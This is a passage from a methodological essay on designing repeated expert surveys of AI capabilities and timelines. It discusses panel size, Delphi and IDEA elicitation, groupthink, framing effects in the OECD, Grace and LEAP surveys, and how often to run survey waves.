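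The OECD's conclusion is therefore too strong if the aim is to measure opinion, but more reasonable if the aim is to find the truth, since with a correlation of 0.2 the extra 21 experts would reduce the typical error by less than a tenth. Both groups were also more confident about easy questions than hard ones, which may be all that some officials need to know. The OECD actually argued that the benefits of a larger group didn't justify the trouble and cost of recruiting one.

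The danger of small groups was clearer in the OECD's 2021 numeracy assessment, which had 11 experts. Five of them thought AI would fail almost every question, and four were mostly positive. The standard deviation was 35 points, so the average had a standard error of nearly 11 points. The OECD team counted a question as solvable if a majority of the experts thought so, and a single vote often decided the result. On the hardest questions, AI's estimated performance was 35 points lower than in 2016. Adding experts would have made such results less dependent on one person, but it would not have fixed the experts' differing interpretations of the task.

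### Small groups of well-chosen experts

In some other fields, organisers keep groups small. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods used in clinical trials, reports that most of the common procedures recommend 4 to 10 experts. Larger groups are harder to manage, and each person's answers may get less attention. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* similarly found that accuracy on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, improved only slowly after the first 10 forecasters.

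A small group can even beat a large one if the organiser knows whom to choose. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, an early version of *The wisdom of select crowds*, 2014) analysed about 28,000 professional economic forecasts from 1969 to 2009 and 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies. It ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the answers of the best few. Groups of three to six did at least as well as the whole crowd, and consistently better than the single person with the best record.

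Relying on the single top forecaster is risky because past success is partly luck. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. An organiser who averages the top five forecasters only has to identify people who are better than most, and averaging still partly cancels their individual errors.

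Larger datasets also make it possible to choose people by their records. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied an online football game with about 2.5 million players. They used results from earlier seasons to pick skilled groups in advance, and these groups beat the wider crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small, elite crowds also outperformed larger ones in a forecasting competition. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* describes choosing people by how much they contribute to the group's accuracy, which can favour someone who is often right when the others are wrong. In a study of 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, weighting people by this contribution worked better than weighting them by their own accuracy.

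A larger group can also do worse when it decides by majority vote. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. If the experts' errors are independent, one expert will get 60% of the test right, a majority vote of five will get 63%, and a vote of a huge group will get only 50%, because the majority will be right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos) found more generally that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when questions vary in difficulty.

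Choosing a select group is difficult for a new AI survey because most of the research on such groups relies on records of past accuracy, which the survey lacks for most of its experts. Citations and job titles are easy to check, but they may not predict good judgement about AI. People are also easily misled by confidence and talkativeness. A panel gradually builds up accuracy records, so an organiser could start with many experts and later give more weight to those who have done well. However, an organiser who wants to know what the whole field believes, or how much it disagrees, still needs the larger group.

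### Detecting change between waves

Measuring a change in opinion takes more people than measuring opinion once, because both waves contain random error. If each wave has n new respondents, the errors add up, and the variance of the change is

2σ²/n

In a panel, someone who was unusually optimistic in January will probably still be fairly optimistic in July, and this personal leaning mostly cancels out when the organiser subtracts one answer from the other. If r is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, the variance of the change is

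2σ²(1 − r)/n

With r = 0.8, the variance is one-fifth as large, so a panel needs one-fifth as many respondents for the same precision. The table shows how many respondents each wave needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change in average opinion, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points.

| True change | New respondents each time | Panel with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 140 | about 30 |
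| 5 points | about 570 | about 110 |
| 2 points | about 3,500 | about 710 |

A survey that recruits new respondents each time would soon run out of experts. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 conference survey, 570 responses would take about 3,800 invitations. A monthly survey that never invited anyone twice would have to invite about 45,000 people a year, more than twice the 18,459 working addresses that Grace and colleagues had. A panel of LEAP's size could comfortably detect a 5-point change but would probably miss a 2-point one.

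The reduction in sample size depends on the correlation r, which organisers can calculate after two waves. The correlation is likely to be lower when the waves are far apart or when a surprising result changes some people's minds much more than others'. If r fell to 0.5, a panel would still need only half as many people as a survey with new respondents in each wave.

A high correlation is a disadvantage when the aim is to measure average opinion over a year. If 100 panel members answer twice with r = 0.8, their 200 answers are only as informative as answers from 111 different people. New respondents would give a more precise yearly average, if the organiser could find enough of them.

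## Questionnaire or group discussion

Organisers also have to decide whether their experts will answer alone or talk to one another. The organiser combines separate answers arithmetically, usually by averaging them, whereas experts who talk can work towards a shared answer. Baret and colleagues describe the main procedures, several of which mix the two approaches. Procedures that involve more discussion can generally include fewer experts.

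### Experts who answer alone

In a one-off questionnaire, each expert answers once, at a convenient time, without hearing from the others. This format takes the least work for both experts and organisers. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey of conference authors needed no meetings or timetable. Organisers do most of their work before the launch, when they write the questions and build the list of people to invite, so a thousand extra respondents add little work.

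A drawback of questionnaires is that respondents can't ask what a question means, and the organiser may never notice if they misread it. Averaging the answers can also hide knowledge that only one person has. Suppose 11 experts estimate how likely it is that AI can solve a problem. One has read about a system that already does and answers 100%, while the other ten haven't heard of it and answer 25%. The average is 32%, even though one expert knew the right answer.

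Roger Cooke's classical method also tries to give more weight to people like the eleventh expert without any discussion. The organiser adds seed questions on the same subject, whose answers are known to the organiser but not to the experts. For each seed question the experts give a range as well as a central estimate, and the organiser calculates two scores. The calibration score measures how well an expert's ranges match the truth. If someone gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions, about nine of the ranges should contain the right answer. If only four do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 times. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. Together the scores determine how much each expert's other answers count.

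The calculation works for a group of any size, but good seed questions on AI are hard to find. Well-read experts may already know published benchmark results, and the organiser may not know unpublished ones. Skill at estimating benchmark scores may also be a poor predictor of how well someone can judge an unfamiliar science question. Baret and colleagues add that scoring experts may alienate them, which is a serious risk when so few people are qualified.

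### Delphi: discussion in writing

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts may then revise their own. The organiser can repeat this until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor or a forceful talker to sway the group.

Each extra round takes more of the experts' time, and the organisers have to analyse the answers before the next round can start. In 2020, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used a two-round Delphi to draw up a research agenda on forecasting AI progress. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered the first round and 12 the second. Four facilitators ran the process, and much of their work was merging and sorting the experts' written suggestions. Some organisers use the method to bring out disagreement instead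 of reducing it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "policy Delphi" of this kind, held with 29 European experts in mid-2024. The first round was designed to identify the issues that divided them most.

A Delphi can also be much larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The experts estimated how severe each risk was, who was most vulnerable to it and who should deal with it. From the second round onwards, they saw charts of the group's ratings, other participants' comments and summaries of those comments. The work stayed manageable because experts rated only the risks they knew about (34 to 163 raters per risk) and their earlier answers were already filled in when a new round began.

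Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. This is a good completion rate for such a long questionnaire, but it doesn't show how many experts reconsidered their views, because they could finish a round by leaving their old answers unchanged.

Three rounds of written feedback also did not fix a question that fit the severity scale badly. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale listed only harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. The organisers told experts to adapt the column on human rights. The experts' comments showed that they found this difficult and interpreted the questions differently, and Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts. In a meeting, someone would probably have raised the problem in the first few minutes, and the group could have agreed on a meaning before rating anything.

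### The OECD's meeting in 2016

In a facilitated meeting, experts discuss the questions together. The facilitator guides the discussion and has to cover every issue, draw in quiet members and check that everyone has understood the points, without pushing a personal view or ending a debate too early. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, concludes that expert judgement typically needs an experienced facilitator because it is so prone to bias.

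The OECD started with a group discussion in 2016, when it brought 11 computer scientists together for two days to rate AI on the adult-skills test. A meeting made sense because nobody had yet worked out what the experts should be rating. During the discussion, they settled on the imaginary development team and its budget, which gave "current AI" a usable meaning. Without this step, experts answering a questionnaire would each have invented a different rule for what counted as current AI.

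However, the meeting was a poor way to get through 113 questions. Even if the group had spent 16 hours on nothing else, it would have had about eight and a half minutes per question. Everyone had to work at the same pace, with little time to think alone. When someone brought up a technique, the discussion often went no further than naming a research article. Travel costs also limited how many people could take part.

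### The 2021 procedure and its missing second round

For the 2021 follow-up, the OECD separated the rating from the talking. It used a modified Delphi, with a meeting in place of the written summary. OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* sets out the steps:

1. Eleven experts, six of them from the 2016 group, received the test materials a week in advance.
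2. They had two weeks to rate all 113 questions online (57 on literacy and 56 on numeracy). They could return to their answers at any time, and used a mailing list to ask each other questions.
3. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each had a handout showing their own rating of every question beside the group average, and they concentrated on the questions that had divided them most.
4. After the meeting, they could reopen the survey and change their ratings.

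The discussion achieved much of what the OECD had hoped for. Sometimes only one or two experts knew of a system that could do a particular task, and they could now tell the others and share the research behind it. The discussion also showed that some disagreements, notably over the numeracy questions, came from different readings of the task, which the averages alone would not have revealed.

But none of the 11 went back to revise their ratings, though several had said in the meeting how they would change them. Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts may have felt they had already made the revisions by explaining their new views aloud. The questionnaire was also long, and staff thought it impractical to press such busy people further. The meeting therefore used 44 hours of expert time and changed none of the attendees' recorded ratings.

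In its later studies, the OECD dropped the option to revise ratings and supplemented the ratings with what experts said in the meetings. This was reasonable for a single report, because the experts often agreed in conversation when their ratings differed. It is less suitable for a repeated survey, because staff have to decide what the group's view was. A different team two years later might summarise the same conversation differently, so part of an apparent change in AI could come from how the discussions were summarised.

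The experts had focused on the questions with the strongest disagreement, so OECD staff could have asked them to rate only those again before the call ended. Ten questions at one minute each would have taken ten minutes.

### IDEA: estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") makes the second estimate a fixed part of the procedure. The standard guide is *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017). Experts first study the question and make a private estimate. They then compare estimates in a facilitated discussion, usually online, and make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let experts share evidence, and they don't have to agree. In the version described by Baret and colleagues,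 the organiser also weights the experts by their performance on seed questions, as in Cooke's method.

Two recent studies used IDEA to turn benchmark scores into estimates of risk. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot study of how much AI would help a criminal group create malware. Murray and colleagues put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI could solve.

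The workshop lasted two hours and allowed 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to make the final estimate. At that pace, the OECD's 113 questions would have taken 28 hours. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The organisers had to discard two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop showed that they had misread the question and that the five-minute discussion hadn't corrected the mistake.

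The second study allowed far more time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They estimated how AI at five levels of ability would change ten features of a ransomware attack, such as the number of attackers and the damage done. This made about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a written reason. The experts worked in their own time, met for an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then went through the estimates again.

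This took weeks or months. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), puts the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for a single type of attack. The team had described nine types, but asked the human experts about only one and used language models to produce estimates for all nine. There were also signs that the experts didn't weigh every answer carefully. For one feature of the attack, one expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability, and another gave a figure three times lower than the starting value supplied.

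An IDEA exercise can include more people if the organiser adds groups. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a remote exercise in which 76 participants, in eight groups, estimated future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. But every group needs its own discussion, so adding participants creates more work for the organisers than it would with a questionnaire.

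### The risk of groupthink

Discussion can make a group more confident without making it more accurate. In groupthink, members value agreement so much that they stop questioning the shared view. Discussion may also move a group toward a more extreme version of the opinion it started with.

The malware pilot gives a small example, because its organisers had split the experts into two groups. These are the estimates for the fourth task:

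| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A came to believe that an AI able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that solving tidy puzzles was weak evidence of being able to do the messier work of building real malware. An organiser who ran only one group would have seen close agreement and might have trusted it.

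Five people are too few to show how often this happens, and agreement is sometimes a sign that the discussion worked. On the first task, one member of Group B went from 75% to 30% after talking to two colleagues who had both answered about 25%. The expert may have realised that the first answer rested on a misreading, or may have given way to the majority, and the estimates would be the same in either case. Private second estimates and written reasons reduce the pressure to conform, and the organiser can compare the group's answers with those of a second group that never meets the first.

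### Choosing a procedure

Organisers usually have to settle for less than the ideal procedure. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, observe that most practitioners balance best practice against practical constraints. The AI studies show how steep the trade is:

| Study | Experts | Contact between experts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2016 | 11 | Meeting in person | Two days |
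| OECD, 2021 | 11 | Online meeting | Two weeks to rate, then four hours |
| Malware pilot, 2025 | 7 answered everything | Online meeting in two groups | Two hours |
| Ransomware study, 2025 | 9 | Online meeting between two rounds | Weeks or months |
| Delphi on AI risks, 2025 | 272 | Written summaries only | Three monthly rounds |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 2,778 | None | 16 minutes (median) |

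None of the studies with a live discussion had more than 11 experts, partly because each person has less time to speak in a larger group. In a four-hour meeting, 11 people can speak for about 22 minutes each, but 100 people would have less than two and a half. The malware pilot's organisers kept their groups even smaller, because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

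Group discussion is most useful when the experts come from different specialties and the questions are hard to interpret, as they were for the OECD. It is also more likely to produce agreement on ratings of current AI than on forecasts, where independent answers show the range of opinion more accurately. A questionnaire is better when the questions are clear and the aim is to learn what a whole field expects.

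An organiser who needs both detailed discussion and a large sample could begin with a dozen experts from several specialisms. They would discuss the draft questions, point out ambiguous ones and list the AI systems that raters should know about. The organiser could then send the corrected questionnaire and the list to several hundred people. This larger group still couldn't ask questions, but fewer of them would rate AI without knowing what it could already do.

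## Writing questions that mean the same thing each time

A repeated survey measures change by comparing answers from different waves, so its questions have to keep the same meaning. In the earlier example, the share of researchers who thought AI could reliably plan a business trip rose from 40% in January to 55% in July. If the organiser had dropped the word "reliably" in July, part of that rise would have come from the easier question, and nobody could tell how much. Inviting more researchers would not help, because they would all have read the same altered question.

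A question's meaning can also shift while its wording stays the same, because experts fill gaps in the question with their own assumptions, and those assumptions change as the technology does.

### Why the OECD's numeracy score fell

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares experts' ratings of AI on the adult-skills test in 2016 and 2021. By majority vote, AI's literacy score rose from 55% to 80%, which is consistent with the arrival of large language models between the two surveys. Its numeracy score fell from about 80% to 66%.

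The OECD called this drop implausible. AI in general had improved, but the experts thought its ability to solve this kind of mathematics problem had probably changed little, because few researchers or companies had worked on it. That might explain a flat score, but a lower one makes sense only if the 2016 experts had been too generous, since the techniques of 2016 were still available in 2021.

The 35-point drop on the hardest questions is based on very few questions. That level has only six, and OECD staff left out any on which the experts were tied. The published percentages imply that AI could solve three of the remaining four questions in 2016 and two of the remaining five in 2021.

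The bigger problem was that experts interpreted the task differently. In one numeracy question, test-takers use a salesperson's mileage log to work out the expenses for the last trip, multiplying the miles by a fixed rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts argued that developers could train an existing system on many similar tables until it got this right. Others agreed, but thought the same system also had to handle every other question in the test, including those with maps, graphs and pictures, and doubted that anyone could build it. The experts had instructions to imagine one system for the whole test, but some didn't.

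Experts generally gave high ratings if they pictured narrow systems and low ratings if they pictured a general one. Five experts had average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four had averages between 80% and 100%. Yet in discussion both groups seemed to agree that a collection of narrow systems could pass the test and that a machine with general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

The experts had also become more certain. In 2016, about half of the numeracy questions drew at least three answers of "maybe" or "don't know", compared with 18% in 2021. But the average majority shrank from 74% to 62% of those giving a definite answer. The OECD suggests that the growing amount of research may have given experts more to disagree about. Experts who confidently disagree may also be interpreting the question differently, and the discussion showed that many of them were.

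Six experts took part in both years, so their ratings show what happened without the change in membership. The table gives the share of numeracy questions that each of them thought AI could solve, leaving out "maybe" answers.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
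| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Average of all six | 58% | 67% |
| Average without Rus | 56% | 80% |

A panel member can still read the same question differently five years later. Rus explained that he had assumed a more general system in 2021 than in 2016, and this change alone lowered the average increase from about 24 points to 8. Even with his ratings included, a majority vote of these six experts gives a higher score in 2021 at every level of difficulty, while a majority vote of the full groups gives a lower one.

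### What the new instructions repaired

OECD staff worked with some of the experts to revise the exercise. They made four main changes:

- Experts received a description of the skills the test measures, along with nine sample questions of different formats and difficulty.
- Before rating anything, experts described one AI system that could attempt the whole test.
- The imaginary budget rose from one million dollars to the size of a major commercial AI project.
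- Experts could assume that someone had converted the questions into a convenient format, so that AI would not fail merely because it couldn't click on an answer.

Four specialists in mathematical reasoning tried the new version in September 2022. They found the task clear, and the range of question types no longer caused disagreement among them. But according to the OECD, one still gave very low ratings, another gave mostly high ones, and two were in between. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was 24 points, down from 35 in 2021 but slightly above the 22 of 2016. Four experts are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the drop since 2021.

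This time the specialists disagreed about which date to judge, so they gave very different numbers even though all four held much the same view of AI. The imaginary team still had up to a year, and AI research on mathematics had sped up since the first round. Three specialists reasoned that a team starting now would probably succeed within the year. The lowest rater agreed that AI would probably be able to pass the test within a year, but he judged the techniques as they stood that day.

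The OECD proposes to fix this by shortening the time frame. It would be clearer still to ask separately whether any existing system can solve the problem today and whether a team could adapt a system to solve it within, say, three months.

The new instructions also made the ratings harder to compare with earlier ones. An expert who imagines a major commercial project should give higher ratings than one who imagines a million-dollar project, even if AI hasn't changed. The OECD nevertheless combined the four specialists' ratings with those of the 11 earlier experts before comparing them with the 2016 results. The two groups' overall scores were similar, so this probably did little harm, but such changes could add up over a longer series of surveys.

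It is also hard to tell how well the instructions work elsewhere. The OECD reports that experts used them for the PISA science questions and disagreed much less. But those questions are mostly text, and experts had agreed about as closely on the literacy test under the old instructions. For workplace tasks, OECD staff tried a different approach in 2022. According to Margarita Kalamova of the OECD, they had experts rate AI on several abilities that each task requires, hoping the experts would think less about the details of a particular job.

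### "Tasks" and "occupations"

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. The surveys of conference authors show a very large one. The date of 2047 from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

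The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap, and the two versions differed in more than their definitions. Before forecasting full automation, respondents in one group considered several particular occupations, which may have reminded them how much some jobs involve. Only the other group was told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Some people also reject the premise that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, since a job may require more.

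This gap casts more doubt on the dates themselves than on the trend. The organisers asked both versions in 2022 and 2023, so each can be compared with its own earlier result. The date for tasks became 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116. Researchers evidently expected faster progress than before, but putting a precise number of years on the shift would be rash.

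The choice of version also affects which forecast the public sees. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, because earlier summaries showed only the answers about tasks. This is sensible as long as the organisers combine them in the same way in every wave. If they gave more weight to the question about occupations one year, the forecast date would be years later even if no expert had changed their mind.

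Researchers lose this protection when they rewrite a question outright. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the central definition from machines doing every task to machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines meeting the new definition by 2060, compared with 2061 for the 2016 definition.

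The dates are nearly identical, but the new target should be easier to reach, so they don't show that opinion stayed the same. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, the median respondent expected an even chance of AI being able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. If the researchers surveyed in 2019 saw a similar difference, they may have become considerably more pessimistic since 2016, with the easier definition hiding the change. But the published dates would fit equally well if they had paid little attention to the percentage.

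An organiser who needs to change a question can keep the results comparable by using both wordings for one wave and randomly assigning half of the respondents to each. The difference between the halves' average answers shows how much the new wording shifts them. With 300 respondents and a standard deviation of 30 points, this difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is good enough for most purposes. With the OECD's 11 experts, it would be about 18 points. A small survey therefore has to either keep a flawed question or start a new series that can't be reliably linked to the old one.

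### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In LEAP's first wave, the organisers described slow and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, with a moderate level in between. Under slow progress, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday. Household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Under rapid progress, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cancer cures on its own.

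The organisers asked what percentage of LEAP's panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They asked this instead of how likely each scenario was because a forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding how it turned out. No measurement can settle whether progress has been "moderate", but organisers can count a vote and use it to score the forecasts.

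The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that these figures were predicted vote shares. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win, so readers can't simply treat a vote share as a probability.

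The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference in detail. Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

LEAP's scoring penalises the square of each error, so 35% is also the answer that gives her the best expected score. If the organisers had penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would have been 20%. Both answers differ from her 23% estimate of rapid progress. Under LEAP's scoring, her best answer would match that estimate if she expected the whole panel to vote the same way and to be right.

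Few respondents probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what the percentage meant. One superforecaster on the panel later wrote that he had misread the question. Others probably did too, so the answers may mix probabilities with predicted votes.

The organisers accepted the point about reporting and corrected both the main report and the announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Both now describe 23% as the share of panel members whom the average expert expects to choose rapid progress. This describes the question accurately, but it can't show what each respondent meant. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed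 that one faulty question did not invalidate the report, and suggested asking for the probability directly and using a separate question about the vote for scoring.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slowest included a good deal of progress, so respondents could not choose a future in which AI barely improved. Offering only these three might make rapid change seem normal and pull the answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, another of the report's authors, replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one covered anything slower, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. He added that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI progress during 2026 has made parts of that scenario, such as the software work, look less ambitious than they did to critics in 2025.

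Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, argued that the answers showed no serious bias. He reasoned that most respondents couldn't have seen the slow scenario as a wildly high minimum, because they had given it substantial but limited support. Bouchard answered that nobody can find a framing effect by looking at only one version of a question. Bouchard is right about this, since the forecasts for 2047 would have looked reasonable if Grace and colleagues had never asked about occupations.

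Bouchard cites an even larger effect from a 2023 survey by the same institute. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy sees this mainly as a difficulty with measuring very small probabilities. The distinction is fair, since LEAP's scenarios are not remote possibilities. He also said LEAP's organisers were testing different framings within the panel.

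One test would be to show a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with little or no progress. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats four broad paths as plausible, from a plateau at about today's level to accelerating progress. If the extra option drew only people who would otherwise have chosen "slow", the original design would have done little harm. If support for "rapid" fell as well, Bouchard's suspicion would look justified.

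### Fitting the questions into a short survey

Definitions, examples and exceptions can prevent misunderstandings, but reading them takes time that respondents could have spent on other questions. Organisers with many questions therefore often give each person only some of them.

In random routing, the survey software randomly chooses which questions each respondent sees. Grace and colleagues showed most of their 2023 questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. With 2,778 respondents, even a question shown to 5% would reach about 139 people.

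Suppose an organiser has 40 questions and 300 respondents, and each person will answer eight. The number of answers per question is

300 × 8 ÷ 40 = 60

Each expert answers only a fifth of the questions. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of each average is 3.9 points, compared with 1.7 if every expert had answered every question. This loss of precision is reasonable if most experts would have abandoned a 40-question survey.

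If software picks eight questions independently for each person, the number of answers per question will vary by chance, with most questions getting between 46 and 74. The organiser can avoid this with an incomplete block design, which means planning the sets of questions in advance so that each question appears equally often and the sets overlap in a regular way. For example, the organiser could divide the 40 questions into ten packs of four and give each person two packs. There are 45 possible pairs of packs, so six or seven people would receive each pair, and every question would get about 60 answers.

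The overlap helps the organiser compare questions. If one group answered questions 1 to 8 and another answered questions 9 to 16, the second set might have a higher average only because its group was more optimistic. With overlapping packs, some people answer questions from both sets, and the organiser can use their answers to separate the effect of optimistic respondents from the effect of easier questions.

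This method doesn't work with 33 respondents. Each question would get only six or seven answers, with a standard error of almost 12 points, and at least 12 of the 45 pairs of packs would go to nobody. Even if all 33 people answered every question, no question could reach 60 answers. The OECD's PISA tests can give each pupil only part of the full set of questions because thousands of pupils take them.

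If the software draws a new random set of questions for each panel member in the next wave, only about 12 of the 60 people who answered a question will see it again. The organiser then loses most of the benefit of following the same individuals. It is better to give members the same questions each time, at least for the most important trends, and to use random sets for the rest.

### Questions that AI outgrows

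A question can also stop being useful because AI has become too good at answering it. In 2016, the OECD's experts already thought AI could solve all of the easiest literacy questions. The score was still 100% in 2021, so these questions could not measure any of the progress in between. In 2021, the experts expected AI to be able to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. If they were right, asking the same questions again would give a score of 100% on all of them.

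Harder questions would restore some room for improvement, but the organiser would then have to connect the new scores with the old. Harder questions could be added to the OECD test's 500-point scale, but that scale ranks questions by how many adults answer them correctly, and AI doesn't struggle with the same questions as people. The OECD's experts put AI at 67% on the easiest numeracy questions and 75% on the next level up. A question that most adults get wrong may be easy for AI, so human difficulty is a poor guide to how much AI has improved.

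A safer method is to replace questions gradually. If an organiser changes five of 40 questions in each wave, the other 35 still allow a direct comparison with the previous wave. The organiser has to add new questions while the old ones still produce a range of answers, because once every expert rates AI at 100% on the old set, it no longer helps to put the new questions on the same scale.

Removing tasks that AI has mastered can also push the average forecast later, even if no expert has changed a forecast. Suppose experts expect three tasks to become feasible in 2027, 2032 and 2040, for an average of 2033. If AI masters the first task on time and the organiser removes it from the list, the average of the other two is 2036. Organisers should therefore compare the same tasks across waves and report newly added ones separately.

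Dated reference points prevent some of this drift. In LEAP's scenarios, AI has an ability only if using it costs no more than paying a suitable human professional in 2025 for the same amount of time. Panel members can apply that standard in 2030 even if wages have changed. The OECD's instruction to imagine a year of development was less stable because a year of engineering could achieve far more in 2022 than in 2016, which made the later test easier.

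## How often to ask, and keeping people in the panel

Survey answers start to age as soon as people give them, because AI keeps improving while the organisers analyse the results and prepare the next wave. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the pace with time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the system completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months they would have grown by a factor of

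2^(t/3.6)

This comes to 21% in one month and almost two doublings in seven months, by which time AI could complete tasks nearly four times as long. The OECD finalised the ratings for its AI capability indicators in November 2024 and published them seven months later, in June 2025. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and other abilities may be improving at a different pace, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how quickly a survey goes out of date.

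### Intervals and delays

The OECD originally aimed to update its measures every two to five years. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. In five years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 100,000 hours, or some 50 years of full-time work. Nobody should expect the trend to hold that long, but a five-year interval is clearly too long for a policymaker who wants to know what AI can do now.

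The surveys of conference authors have been unevenly spaced. AI Impacts lists editions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and another followed in 2024. Zhang and colleagues collected answers in 2019, about halfway through the first gap, but didn't publish them until 2022, the year of the next edition. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then jumped between 2022 and 2023. The 2016 and 2023 editions alone would not have shown that nearly all of the change came after 2022.

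The table compares several delays. Its last column shows how much time horizons would grow over each delay at METR's late-2026 rate.

| Survey | Answers collected | Results published | Delay from first answers | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | 2022 | about 3 years | about 1,000 times |
| LEAP, wave 1 | from June 2025 | 10 November 2025 | about 5 months | 2.6 times |
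| LEAP, wave 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 12 weeks | 1.7 times |
| LEAP, wave 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| LEAP, wave 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | by 3 July 2026 | at most 6½ weeks | 1.3 times |
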